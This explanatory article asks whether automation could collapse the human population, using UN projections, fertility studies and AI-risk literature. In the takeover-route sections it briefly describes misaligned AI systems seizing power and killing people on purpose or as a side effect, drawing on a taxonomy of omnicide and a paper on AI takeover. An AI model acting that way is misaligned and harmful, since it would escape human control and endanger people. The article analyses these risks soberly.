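# Could powerful automation lead to a collapse of the human population?

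## What is being claimed

Some economists, AI researchers and political writers argue that the human population could fall drastically once machines can do the work and the fighting that people do now. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) presents the strongest published version, in which robots end up serving "a tiny elite in palace households" and the rest of humanity is "eliminated". Carvalho, an Oxford economist, calls this outcome a tail risk (unlikely, but bad enough to plan for).

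Powerful people have long had a practical reason to keep large numbers of others alive and fairly healthy, because employers have needed workers, armies have needed soldiers and governments have needed taxpayers. The argument is that automation could remove that reason. Writers differ on how the population would then fall. People might have fewer children or lose the means to live, rulers might neglect or kill those they no longer need, or AI systems might take control themselves.

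These scenarios are conditional. Many people could die or never be born if machines reach a certain point and certain people or systems then behave in a certain way. Theories of a depopulation plot claim instead that somebody already intends this, and they would need evidence of that intention. Carvalho offers no such evidence and does not claim to.

### The steps of the argument

The argument depends on the claims that machines will replace human workers and soldiers, that someone powerful will control those machines, and that the human population will fall as a result. A reader can accept any one of these claims and still reject the next.

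Full automation means that machines can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as people. Researchers have used nearly the same definition in surveys of their colleagues. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes one from 2016, which asked when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Both definitions concern what machines can do, not what people let them do. A fully automated economy could still employ human judges because the law requires them, or human nurses because patients prefer them. The argument probably requires only that an economy shed most of its workers, which could happen well before machines can do every job.

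Soldiers matter separately because a ruler who wants to use force against a population needs people willing to apply it, and they may refuse. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats the loss of this check as a greater long-run danger than inaccurate robot weapons, since military AI could let a small group rule everyone else without "the cooperation of citizen soldiers". As a remedy, Hibbard suggests AI systems that choose their actions by human values, which would be unlikely to stage a coup for an elite. That helps only if whoever commissions the weapons wants them to have such values.

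Political writers argue that the outcome depends mostly on who controls the machines. In the essay *Four Futures*, Peter Frase, an editor at *Jacobin* magazine, assumes full automation and argues that very different societies could follow. Energy and raw materials may be abundant or scarce, and people may share wealth as equals or live under an elite that controls access to it. Frase classes two of the four combinations as kinds of socialism and two as kinds of barbarism. In a later book of the same name, quoted in the *New Statesman*, Frase writes that who gains from automation is "a consequence not of the robots themselves, but of who owns them". In AI takeover scenarios, the AI itself holds power instead of its owners.

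The weakest step in the argument seems to be the one from an unneeded workforce to a smaller population. In one of Frase's two unequal futures, goods are abundant and the owners of patents and copyrights live on licence fees. They don't need most people as producers, but they still need customers, and the difficulty is getting money to those customers. Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with the computer scientist David Duvenaud presents an opposing view, that once AI does everything more cheaply, citizens become a liability to the state rather than an asset. That may be right, but states still support millions of people who do no paid work, above all pensioners. The comparison is limited, though, because pensioners can vote and their children pay taxes.

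### How large a fall, and how fast

Public debate uses the word "collapse" loosely. The United Nations' *World Population Day* (2025) mentions warnings of "population collapse" that falling fertility rates have prompted, at a time when the total is still growing. Stricter meanings are easy to give:

- **Population decline** is any sustained fall in the number of living people, however small.
- **Population collapse** is a fall of more than half from the peak, from any cause.
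- **Extinction** is the death of the last human being.
- **Existential risk** is a risk of extinction, or of an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects.

The demographer Joseph Chamie, a former director of the United Nations Population Division, puts the world's population in 2026 at 8.3 billion in IPS's *Planet Earth’s Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026). A fall of 10% would leave about 7.5 billion people, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-2010s. A fall of 50% would leave 4.15 billion, slightly more than in 1974. A fall of 90% would leave 830 million, fewer than in 1804, when the total first reached one billion. A fall of 99% would leave 83 million, about the present population of Germany, which Rhein-Zeitung's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* puts at 83.5 million.

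Collapse is measured from the peak population, so the threshold rises as the population grows. The threshold is 4.15 billion today. If the population first grows to the 10.3 billion that the United Nations (2024) expects in the 2080s, the threshold will be 5.15 billion.

Even a 99% population loss would leave 83 million survivors, so it would not be extinction, and it need not be an existential catastrophe either. World population once doubled in 47 years, from two billion to four. At that pace, the survivors would need a little over three centuries to return to 8.3 billion, if they kept the freedom and the means to do it. Conversely, a tyranny that could never end might count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

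Critch and Krueger consider only extinction, because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters, whereas wider catastrophes require more speculation. This is reasonable for their purpose of guiding technical research, but it leaves out a population fall of half, or of nine tenths.

Speed matters as much as size. World population changes by births minus deaths and by nothing else, since migration only moves people around:

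*population next year = population this year + births − deaths*

The human population would have to shrink by about 0.7% a year to halve in a century, and by about 6.7% a year to halve in a decade. In the first year of the faster decline, deaths would have to exceed births by more than 550 million. Falling births alone cannot shrink the population that fast. Even if nobody had another child from tomorrow on, it would shrink only as fast as people died of the usual causes, and with life expectancy at about 73 years, most of today's ten-year-olds would be alive in 2080. Any collapse within a decade or two would therefore require an enormous number of early deaths.

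### Did anyone intend it?

The same number of deaths could come from a war, a famine that nobody planned or a machine pursuing its own ends. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to sort such cases. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley and Jacob Tsimerman a mathematician at Toronto, and they wrote for people who hear that AI might kill everyone and ask how. Their subject is omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort every possible case with a decision tree, which amounts to asking these questions in order and stopping at the first yes:

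1. Did the deaths come about without any intent to kill? Then the omnicide is unintentional.
2. Did a state hold the intent?
3. Did some other institution hold it, such as a company?
4. Did individuals hold it, that is, a fairly small group outside any state or large institution?
5. Did the AI itself hold it?

Every omnicide that involves AI falls under at least one of the five headings, and a case that fits several counts only under the earliest. A killing that a government and its AI system both intended therefore counts as the work of a state, and the fifth heading covers only cases in which no human meant to kill.

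Critch and Tsimerman call an omnicide intentional if someone sets out to kill part of the population and almost everyone dies. They borrow this from the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer is also responsible for killing bystanders. So a war that escalates until hardly anyone is left belongs in the category of intentional omnicide by states, even if no government wanted that result.

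Even a complete list of scenario types doesn't show how likely each type is, and Critch and Tsimerman assign no probabilities. They present their scenarios as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Sorting the scenarios is useful because different types need different responses. For example, a treaty between states will do little about an economic process that nobody controls.

The tree doesn't handle deaths that are foreseen but not intended well. For example, a government that no longer needs a region's workers might stop paying for its hospitals and food imports, knowing that people will die but not aiming to kill them. A strict reading of the tree would put this under unintentional omnicide, along with accidents that nobody foresaw. For most purposes it seems closer to killing, because the government could have prevented the deaths and chose not to.

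Critch and Tsimerman also leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. They apologise in case the omission turns out to be a conceptual or moral failing. It is hardly a failing in a study of omnicide, but anyone estimating the future population has to add falling births to the five headings, because they also reduce the total. The United Nations reports that in more than half of all countries, women already have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the number that keeps a population constant without migration. Whether automation has much to do with this is a separate question.

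### Four routes to a smaller population

A collapse caused by **fewer births** would be slow. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) cites a low-birth scenario from the United Nations in which the population falls from 8.9 billion in 2053 to 7.0 billion in 2100. That is a drop of about a fifth in 47 years, and at the same average rate the population would take about 135 years to halve. A single country can shrink faster. The United Nations' *Our growing population* projects that China will lose more than half of its people by 2100.

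**Lost livelihoods** means that people can no longer earn enough to live on and nobody makes up the difference. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) call the extreme form "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to meet basic needs although the economy around them looks rich. This can happen without anyone wishing them harm, if machines make more profitable use of the resources people need and necessities become more expensive or disappear from the market. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen gradually and unevenly, which suggests decades rather than months, although a region that lost its food supply entirely would have much less time.

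**Neglect or killing by rulers** covers actions by states, companies and any small group of individuals with comparable power. Critch and Tsimerman also worry about terrorist groups that want everyone dead, but that concern has little to do with the argument from automation, because such a group does not need machines to have replaced the workforce first. Withdrawing support from people takes effect over years, while an armed campaign could kill them much sooner.

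**Takeover by AI** is the route on which history offers the least guidance. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers humans. Such a takeover need not kill anyone, so reducing the population would take a further step. The cause usually proposed is a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. It might kill people on purpose or as a side effect of other actions. Deaths of the second kind are unintentional in Critch and Tsimerman's tree. This route may not require full automation. Critch and Krueger think it conceivable that AI could cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence.

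The routes can occur together. People who lose their income may also have fewer children, and a ruler who hands the army to machines makes a takeover easier. The speeds given here are rough judgements, and the one for takeover is little more than a guess.

| Route | Who acts | Intent to kill | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer births | Individuals and couples | None | Generations; a global halving takes about a century or longer |
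| Lost livelihoods | Firms, owners and buyers, with no one in charge | None | Probably decades; years where food supplies fail |
| Neglect or killing by rulers | A government, company or small group that controls the machines | Ranges from indifference to a deliberate decision | Years for neglect; possibly months for killing |
| Takeover by AI | AI systems | Possible, though deaths could also be a side effect | Unknown; anything from days to decades |

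## What population projections say

A population projection is a calculation of how many people will be alive in future years if births, deaths and migration follow stated paths. No leading projection shows the world's population collapsing this century, and the United Nations expects it to grow for another half century or more. These projections are a baseline for the argument about automation because they show the population to expect if automation has little effect on births and deaths.

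### How a projection works

Demographers mostly use the cohort-component method. A cohort is everyone born in the same year or span of years, and the components are births, deaths and migration. For one country the calculation goes like this:

1. Count the males and females at each age.
2. Multiply each group by its survival rate, the share who will live another year, and make the survivors a year older.
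3. Add the people who move in and subtract those who move out.
4. Multiply the number of women at each age by the fertility rate for that age, which is the average number of births per woman in a year. The sum is the number of newborns.
5. Start again from the new population, and repeat for every year up to the end date.

*Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (2018) condenses this into two equations, one for people already alive and one for newborns:

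*people aged a + 1 next year = people aged a this year × survival rate at age a + net migration*

*newborns next year = sum over all ages of (women of that age × fertility rate at that age)*

Do the Math's *Peak Population Projections* gives an example of a survival rate. The world had 166.6 million men aged 55 to 59 in 2015 and 155.0 million aged 60 to 64 in 2020, so 93% of them survived the five years.

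The total fertility rate is the sum of the fertility rates at all ages. Replacement fertility is a little above two because only about 48.3% of newborns are girls, so a woman needs an average of about 2.07 births to have one daughter. Some girls die before they can become mothers, which raises the figure to 2.1, or more where many children die.

The arithmetic of a population projection is easy, but choosing future rates is hard, so United Nations demographers simulate many futures. *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections* (Ševčíková, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. A statistical model generates many possible paths for each country's fertility and life expectancy. The demographers then convert each path into rates for each age and use them to project the population. The methodology report for the UN Population Division's *World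 Population Prospects 2024* (2024) defines the medium scenario, the source of most headlines, as the average of several thousand such paths.

### Why numbers keep rising after fertility falls

A population can keep growing after fertility drops below replacement if fertility was high in the past, because many young people have yet to have children and the generation now reaching old age is small. Demographers call this population momentum.

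The effect is easier to see in a simplified world where everyone lives to exactly 75 and the total fertility rate falls to 1.9 today and stays there. Each 25-year generation is about 90% as large as the one before (1.9 ÷ 2.1). The starting figures below (in billions) are invented, but they add up to roughly today's world population.

| | Aged 0–24 | Aged 25–49 | Aged 50–74 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
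| Today | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| In 25 years | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 9.1 |
| In 50 years | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| In 75 years | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 8.1 |

Fertility is below replacement from the start of the projection, but the population still grows by more than a billion in 25 years because 3.0 billion children are born while 1.9 billion old people die. The population falls only once the large generations grow old.

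The UN Population Division attributes 79% of the growth it expects by 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to momentum, because it expects the number of women of childbearing age to rise from nearly 2.0 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. Momentum can also shrink a population. In countries whose populations have already peaked, the number of women of childbearing age will probably fall by a third by 2054, and some of these countries would keep shrinking even if fertility recovered substantially.

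### The United Nations projection

In the UN's medium scenario, the world's population grows from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN estimates an 80% chance that the population will peak before 2100, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

The UN lowered its long-term population projections in both 2022 and 2024. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), the 2019 edition projected that the population would reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing. The 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition projected a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. New editions usually come every two years, but in late October 2026 the UN Population Division still presented the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

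The UN also publishes a low-fertility scenario, in which women have about half a child fewer on average than in the medium scenario. In the low-fertility scenario, which Wood Mackenzie cites, the population falls from 8.9 billion in 2053 to 7.0 billion in 2100, more than three billion below the medium scenario.

Other research groups' projections mostly fall between the two. The Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna, which asks panels of experts about long-term fertility, projects about 9.9 billion people in 2100. The Lancet's *World population likely to shrink after mid-century* (2020) reports a forecast by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle of a peak of 9.7 billion in 2064 and 8.8 billion in 2100. In that forecast, 23 countries, including Japan, Thailand, Italy and Spain, lose more than half of their people, as China does in the UN's projection.

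### The case for an earlier peak

In *Terra Incognita*, which they circulated in August 2026, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) think that the UN's medium scenario is too high. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Up to the peak at least, their central expectation is close to the UN's low-fertility scenario.

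Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also think that world fertility has probably just dropped below replacement, which the UN does not expect for another two decades. Their argument rests partly on a higher replacement threshold. The usual figure of 2.1 applies to countries where few children die, and they put the figure for the whole world closer to 2.20.

Their statistical work uses a single-factor model of 236 countries and territories since 1950. A model of this kind splits each country's fertility history into a part that all countries share and a part of its own. In outline:

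*fertility in a country in a given year = the country's own trend + (its sensitivity × the common factor that year) + a remainder*

The common factor has one value per year for the whole world, but countries differ in their sensitivity to it, so a worldwide change can affect some more than others. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the common factor peaked in 1978. Countries' own trends now account for most of the change in fertility, and 219 of them point downwards with no sign of levelling off. The fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, whom demographers had expected to keep the average up.

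The result does not rule out a single cause, because one that reached different countries at different dates would also appear in the model as many separate national trends. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that there is such a cause, which they call modernity. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), connects the 1978 peak with the gradual spread of birth control. No downward trend in fertility can continue forever, because the rate cannot go below zero.

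An example in the paper, retold in Chip's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026), shows how little behaviour has to change for the average number of children per woman to fall. Of 100 women, 15 have no children, 10 have one, 60 have two, 10 have three and five have four, which gives an average of 1.8. If 26 have none, 23 have one, 46 have two and five have three, the average falls to 1.3, even though about three quarters of the women have the same number of children as before.

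The most direct evidence against the UN's projections comes from birth registers. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick compared the projections with registered births in 37 countries that have more than a million people and registers the UN considers at least 90% complete. These countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. La Nación's *La carambola a tres bandas de la economía del cambio demográfico* reports that births fell short in 33 of the 37.

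That is a large error for a projection only a year or so old. But the shortfall implies that the UN had expected some 17.7 million births in these countries, only about 13% of the world's total. The date of the global peak depends more on countries that are still growing quickly, many of which lack complete registers. Among these fast-growing countries, the UN has found that fertility fell faster than it expected in Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda, but more slowly in Pakistan, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On this evidence, a peak well before the 2080s looks likely, but a peak in 2056 is much less certain.

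### Technology, war and mass killing

AI is not an input to the UN's population projections, whose thirteen scenarios differ only in their assumptions about fertility, mortality and migration. The UN Population Division's summary of results does advise countries with ageing populations to consider using automation to raise productivity. Technology affects the projections indirectly through life expectancy, which the UN expects to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to about 77.4 in 2054. That rise presumably requires further progress in medicine and public health.

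The UN includes deaths from past conflicts, disasters and epidemics in its mortality estimates, and it adjusts projected mortality individually for some countries. None of its scenarios includes a new world war, a campaign of extermination or an AI takeover. The UN acknowledges in a footnote to the summary that wars, pandemics and economic crises can affect the population in ways that are hard to predict.

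Other projections also leave out automation. The Seattle institute's 2024 model derives fertility from women's education, access to contraception, child mortality and population density. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say in their conclusion that AI could change everything they describe, but they don't develop the point.

The 80% chance of a peak reflects how fertility and life expectancy have varied since 1950, a period with terrible wars and famines but nothing that reduced the world's population, so it is almost no guide to how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is. COVID-19 cut global life expectancy from 72.6 years in 2019 to a low of 70.9, and by 2022 nearly every country had started to return to its earlier level. The world's population grew throughout the pandemic, so only a far deadlier event would noticeably change the long-run total.

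Projections can rule out a collapse within the next few decades from falling births alone. But the UN's projection of 10.2 billion people is not evidence that AI won't kill people, because the UN never considered that question. The UN's downward revisions are not evidence of a depopulation plot either. It made them mainly because women in China and some other large countries had fewer children than it had expected.

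### Projections to 2300

Few demographers project beyond 2100. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) follows the UN's 2022 medium scenario up to that year. After 2100, it assumes that every country moves towards the same fertility rate, by 3% every five years, and that life expectancy rises to 100.

If the world settles at 1.2 children per woman, the present average in East Asia, the population falls to one billion in 2340 and 500 million in 2380. At that pace, the population halves every 40 years, so it would be roughly two billion in 2300 and four billion in 2260, already less than half its peak. At 1.4 children per woman, the population reaches one billion in 2370. A life expectancy of 120 barely changes the result, because the extra years come after the age at which people have children.

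Spears and colleagues present these as answers to "what if" questions and attach no probabilities. In 2004 the UN published its own projection to 2300, in which the population stabilised at about nine billion. As *Dimensions of global population projections* points out, all of the UN's fertility scenarios stayed very close to replacement. Two projections for the same year thus differ by a factor of more than four, mainly because they assume different future fertility rates, which nobody can know.

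Spears and colleagues also cite the statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, who estimate a 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2300. The resulting decline could be slow, because 2.0 children per woman is also below replacement. Eight generations at that rate would reduce nine billion people to about six billion.

### The arithmetic of a long decline

Once a population's age structure has settled, the size of each generation is roughly the size of the previous one multiplied by the total fertility rate and divided by 2.1. The effect compounds, so Fernández-Villaverde compares fertility to an interest rate. The table assumes generations of 30 years and a starting population of nine billion.

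| Total fertility rate | Roughly the level of | Size of each generation relative to the last | Annual decline | Years to halve | Population after eight generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Mexico | 86% | 0.5% | 135 | 2.6 billion |
| 1.66 | United States in 2020 | 79% | 0.8% | 88 | 1.4 billion |
| 1.5 | Europe | 71% | 1.1% | 62 | 610 million |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 57% | 1.8% | 37 | 102 million |
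| 1.0 | | 48% | 2.4% | 28 | 24 million |

Population collapse therefore doesn't require an extraordinary cause. If the whole world had the fertility rate that the United States had in 2020, its population would halve in about 90 years once the decline was fully under way. But fertility would have to stay that low for a long time to cause a collapse.

A much steeper fall has also attracted attention, since the computer scientist Subhash Kak forecasts that only about 100 million people could be left by 2300. Getting there from nine billion in 2056 means shrinking by a factor of 90 in 244 years:

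*annual decline = 1 − (1/90)^(1/244) ≈ 1.8%*

There are about eight 30-year generations in 244 years, and the table shows that a fertility rate of 1.2 over that time gives almost exactly the required fall.

Even that understates how low fertility would have to fall. Births equal deaths at the peak, so in 2056 the population would not yet be shrinking at all, let alone by 1.8% a year. If the rate of decline rose steadily over 60 years, fertility would have to be about 1.1 for the population to reach the same total by 2300. World fertility would also have to fall faster than it has recently. It fell by about a third between 1990 and 2024, from 3.31 to 2.25, and would now have to fall by nearly half in 32 years to reach 1.2 by 2056. Africa's fertility would have to fall too, and then no large region's fertility could recover for more than two centuries. None of this is impossible, but it is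 a much stronger claim than that the world's population will shrink.

### Will fertility recover?

The UN projects that average fertility in countries whose populations have already peaked will rise slightly, to 1.4 births per woman by 2100. Its model assumes that once a country has completed the shift from large families to small ones, its fertility gradually moves towards a long-term level.

Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, doubt that history supports the projected recovery in fertility. They note that statisticians first estimated the recovery phase from 21 countries where fertility had already risen again, 19 of them in Europe. Of the 230 countries and territories in their data, 55 had fertility below 1.5 children per woman by 2006. Fertility later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of these, but in 32 of the 40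 it has since fallen back below 1.5.

Ciganda and colleagues then trained a small neural network on past fertility figures alone, without assuming any recovery. In tests on past data, it predicted fertility fifteen years ahead as accurately as the UN's model. It forecasts that more countries will be below 1.5 in 2038 than the UN expects, but also that fertility will tend to rise slightly in countries below about 1.5 and fall in those above it. These forecasts count against both the UN's optimism and a world stuck at 1.2, although accuracy over fifteen years is little evidence of accuracy out to 2300.

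Annual fertility figures can also mislead. When women postpone having children, the total fertility rate falls, and it recovers when the postponement slows, even if women end up with the same number of children. Cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given period have had by the end of their childbearing years, avoids this problem. Spears and colleagues report that it has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries and has not returned to 2 in any of them. Geruso and Spears (2026) add in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that policies to encourage births can greatly affect the annual figures without much changing how many children women have over their lives.

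*Replacement Fertility* (2024) finds that, in data from 2019, fertility seems to stop falling at high levels of development but does not rise again. The same comparison in a well-known analysis of 2005 data had shown a rise in the most highly developed countries, and demographers once hoped that development itself would raise birth rates.

Another objection is that selection for larger families will end the decline. The blog Overcoming Bias reports that many people, including the economist Bryan Caplan, expect this to happen before long. Children from large families tend to have larger families themselves, so such families should make up a growing share of each generation. For example, if a group of 90 million people, 1% of a world of nine billion, had four children per woman and all their descendants did the same, the group would number more than 15 billion after eight generations.

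Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues reply in *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long term population growth* that heritable fertility does not guarantee growth. The group in the example has to maintain its birth rate and also retain its children as members. If half of each generation leaves and adopts the habits of the majority, the group keeps only two children per woman and slowly shrinks. Birth rates are also falling within almost every group researchers have studied, including all sixteen subdivisions of India in one analysis. A researcher who made the case for selection in a 2019 article concedes on the same blog that it is fair to ask whether fertility will rise above replacement again.

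The reply seems right for this century, because high-fertility groups are too small to change the world total quickly. It is much weaker over eight generations. A forecast of 100 million people in 2300 would be wrong if even one sizeable group kept its high birth rate and most of its children stayed in the group, and nobody can rule that out.

If fertility recovers, the timing of the recovery would affect the size of the final population. Spears and colleagues calculate that a return to replacement fertility beginning in 2125 would leave the population at about eight billion in the long run. If the return began in 2175, after a period of very low fertility, the population would settle at between two and four billion. In their central case, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7% smaller.

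## Whether automation will reduce births

Subhash Kak, who teaches computer science at Oklahoma State University, forecasts a world population of 100 million by 2300. That would require a worldwide fertility rate of about 1.1 or 1.2 for more than two centuries, but it wouldn't require machines to kill anyone or any ruler to want the decline. Kak thinks AI will push births that low. According to NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* (2025), Kak's main reason is that machines will do nearly all the work, and people will hesitate to have children who can expect only unemployment. In an interview with *The Sun*, which Yardbarker summarises, Kak adds that AI will replace some relationships and that children are expensive.

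According to a review of Kak's book in India Currents, Kak blames both AI and the falling value that societies place on raising children. The book concludes that AI "points to an even more drastic population decline" than demographers forecast.

### Where the 100 million comes from

Kak credits the number to unnamed demographers, who supposedly expect it "in 2300 or 2380" as a consequence of AI. The closest published match has nothing to do with AI. Basten, Lutz and Scherbov (2013), in *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, calculated what would happen if every region of the world moved to the same fertility rate by 2050 and stayed there. They repeated the calculation for three ceilings on life expectancy. These are their populations for 2300:

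| Children per woman | Life expectancy up to 90 | Up to 100 | Up to 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 million | 40 million | 60 million |
| 1.25 | 160 million | 200 million | 280 million |
| 1.5 | 720 million | 870 million | 1.14 billion |

Kak's figure of 100 million people falls between the first two rows of the table. Kak may have taken the year 2380 from Spears and colleagues, but in their scenario with 1.2 children per woman, 500 million people are still alive that year.

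Basten and colleagues attached no probabilities to their scenarios because they thought too little was known about living conditions and technology after 2100. Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* describes a study that did estimate probabilities, with a 95% range of 2.3 to 25.8 billion people in 2300. Kak's figure of 100 million is less than a twentieth of the lower end. The study extends the UN's methods, which leave out AI, so it can't refute a forecast about AI. Kak's figure doesn't support such a forecast either, because it only shows what would happen if the whole world had as few children as East Asia has now. Kak adds the claim that AI will cause birth rates to fall that low.

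### Lost jobs and insecurity

People postpone children or go without them in economic downturns, according to research reviewed in *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries* (Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz, 2023). The effect is larger when men and young workers lose their job prospects, and in countries that give the unemployed little support. After a recession, some couples have the children they had put off, but workers whose trade has disappeared may never get the chance.

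*Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2021) is the most relevant test. It followed 741 local labour markets in the United States from 2005 to 2016 and estimated each area's exposure to industrial robots from its historical mix of industries and how quickly each industry adopted robots nationally. American firms might have bought robots for reasons that also affected family life, so the study used robot adoption in the same industries in Europe to isolate the adoption driven by advancing technology.

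Births within marriage were 12% lower and births outside marriage 15% higher in areas where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher (about 1.9 more robots per 1,000 workers). Overall fertility did not change, so robots seem to have affected whether parents were married more than how many children they had. Divorce rose by 9% and cohabitation by 10%. Men lost more pay and employment than women, which narrowed the income gap between them by 4.2%.

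This is weak evidence about full automation. The study compares areas within the country, so it misses any effect robots had on the country as a whole. It covers twelve years, which is too short to show how many children people have over their lives. Robots also replaced workers in only some jobs, while other jobs, especially in services, remained or grew. The same is true of Europe, where the number of robots per manufacturing worker has tripled since the mid-1990s. Matysiak and colleagues found that unemployment did not rise with robot adoption in any of the six countries they examined. They also expected the effect on births to vary by region and to be worst where many men had worked in manufacturing, so births could have fallen in some regions even if the average national effect was zero.

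Other shocks to men's earnings did change the number of births. Anelli and colleagues cite research finding that import competition eliminated American men's factory jobs and reduced both marriage and fertility. Conversely, the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s raised births within marriage, and the more recent fracking boom raised births without affecting marriage. Mind Matters' *If AI Takes Too Many Jobs, Could the Birth Rate Plummet?* mentions a Harvard study that found a couple's risk of divorce was 33% higher if the husband was unemployed, but no higher if the wife was.

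Researchers disagree about why men's jobs matter so much, and the effect of full automation depends heavily on which explanation is right. The economist Gary Becker argued that couples gain from marriage partly because one partner can specialise in earning. If so, marriage would lose that advantage once neither partner can earn, however generous their public income. The sociologist William Julius Wilson put more weight on men's absolute poverty, which a public income could relieve. Anelli and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, because robots reduced men's earnings both absolutely and relative to women's.

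### The cost of raising a child

In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, an interview with the journalist Derek Thompson, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde describes an "educational arms race". A high school degree once led to a middle-class life, but now even a college degree may not. Young people therefore study longer and find partners later, and they know they would have to support any children for many years. Fernández-Villaverde thinks this matters most in China, Korea and Japan, where fertility is among the lowest in the world.

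Partial automation could make the race for qualifications worse by leaving more graduates to compete for fewer good jobs. Full automation might end it, since parents would have little reason to pay for qualifications that no employer wants. Housing could stay expensive even then, because machines could build houses more cheaply but couldn't add land to the cities where people want to live.

Kak's point about children with no prospects has some support, because anxiety about the future is a common explanation for falling births. But poor prospects alone do not prevent births. Thompson points out that people had seven or eight children when food, clothing and housing took everything they earned. They had less choice than people have today. Attitudes can also change quickly without mass unemployment. Thompson cites a 2026 analysis of a Chinese social survey in which the share of young women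 who wanted no children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023. AI had displaced few workers by then, so most of that change must have other causes.

### Phones and AI companions

Technology could also reduce births by keeping people from meeting. Myers and Hooper (2026) tested this in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network, so they compared 914 counties where AT&T's mobile broadband reached more than 90% of the population with 1,399 counties where it reached less than 10%. They gave more weight to the poorly covered counties that most resembled the well-covered ones, either in population or in earlier birth trends.

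They estimate that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5–8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2–6.6% among those aged 20 to 24, with mostly smaller effects at older ages. They conclude that the iPhone accounts for 33–52% of the fall in the general fertility rate (births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44) between 2007 and 2011.

In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, the demographer Jennifer Dowd (2026) is not convinced that it did. AT&T built its network where it expected to make money. Well-covered counties had much higher household incomes than poorly covered ones and were more urban, with an average of about 66% of people living in urban areas, compared with 28%. The Great Recession began in the same year as the iPhone and may have affected births differently in richer, more urban places. After reweighting by population, the control group had an effective sample size of only 77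 counties.

Few people owned an iPhone, either. The blog post *my take on that iphone fertility paper* (2026) puts ownership at 5.5% of American adults in 2010, and Dowd gives 12–13% for those aged 20 to 24 in 2011. If one woman in ten in that age group had an iPhone on average over the period, and the phone affected only its owner, births among owners would have had to fall by a third to two thirds to match the estimates. The estimates can therefore be right only if the iPhone also had large effects on people who didn't own one.

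Myers and Hooper's best answer is that coverage by two other networks, Verizon and Sprint, had no effect on births while those companies had no smartphones to sell, but births in their areas began to fall once they did. In ProMarket, Myers concedes that the design shows "the iPhone moved births, not exactly how". Smartphones probably reduced births somewhat, but it is hard to believe that a device so few people owned caused a third to a half of the decline.

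The evidence is stronger for teenagers. *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) used differences in mobile coverage caused by rugged terrain, and found that coverage reduced teenage births in the United States. A similar comparison found that it also reduced teenage conceptions in England and Wales. American teenagers' time together in person roughly halved, while their digital leisure roughly tripled. The paper's explanation is that teenagers go where their friends are, so once enough of them are on their phones, the rest follow.

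But teenage births can't fall much further in countries where they are already rare. According to Myers and Hooper, between 2007 and 2024 American birth rates fell by 70% at ages 15 to 19 and by 7% at ages 30 to 34, but rose by 14% at ages 35 to 39. A large further decline would have to come from adults who now want children and have them.

AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners, might reduce births by replacing a partner as well as an evening out. They haven't been widely used for long enough for anyone to know how they affect the number of children people have over a lifetime. Counting users won't show whether they reduce births, because a lonely person may turn to a chatbot after failing to find a partner. Companions would reduce births only if they kept people single who would otherwise have found someone and had children.

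### Why births might rise instead

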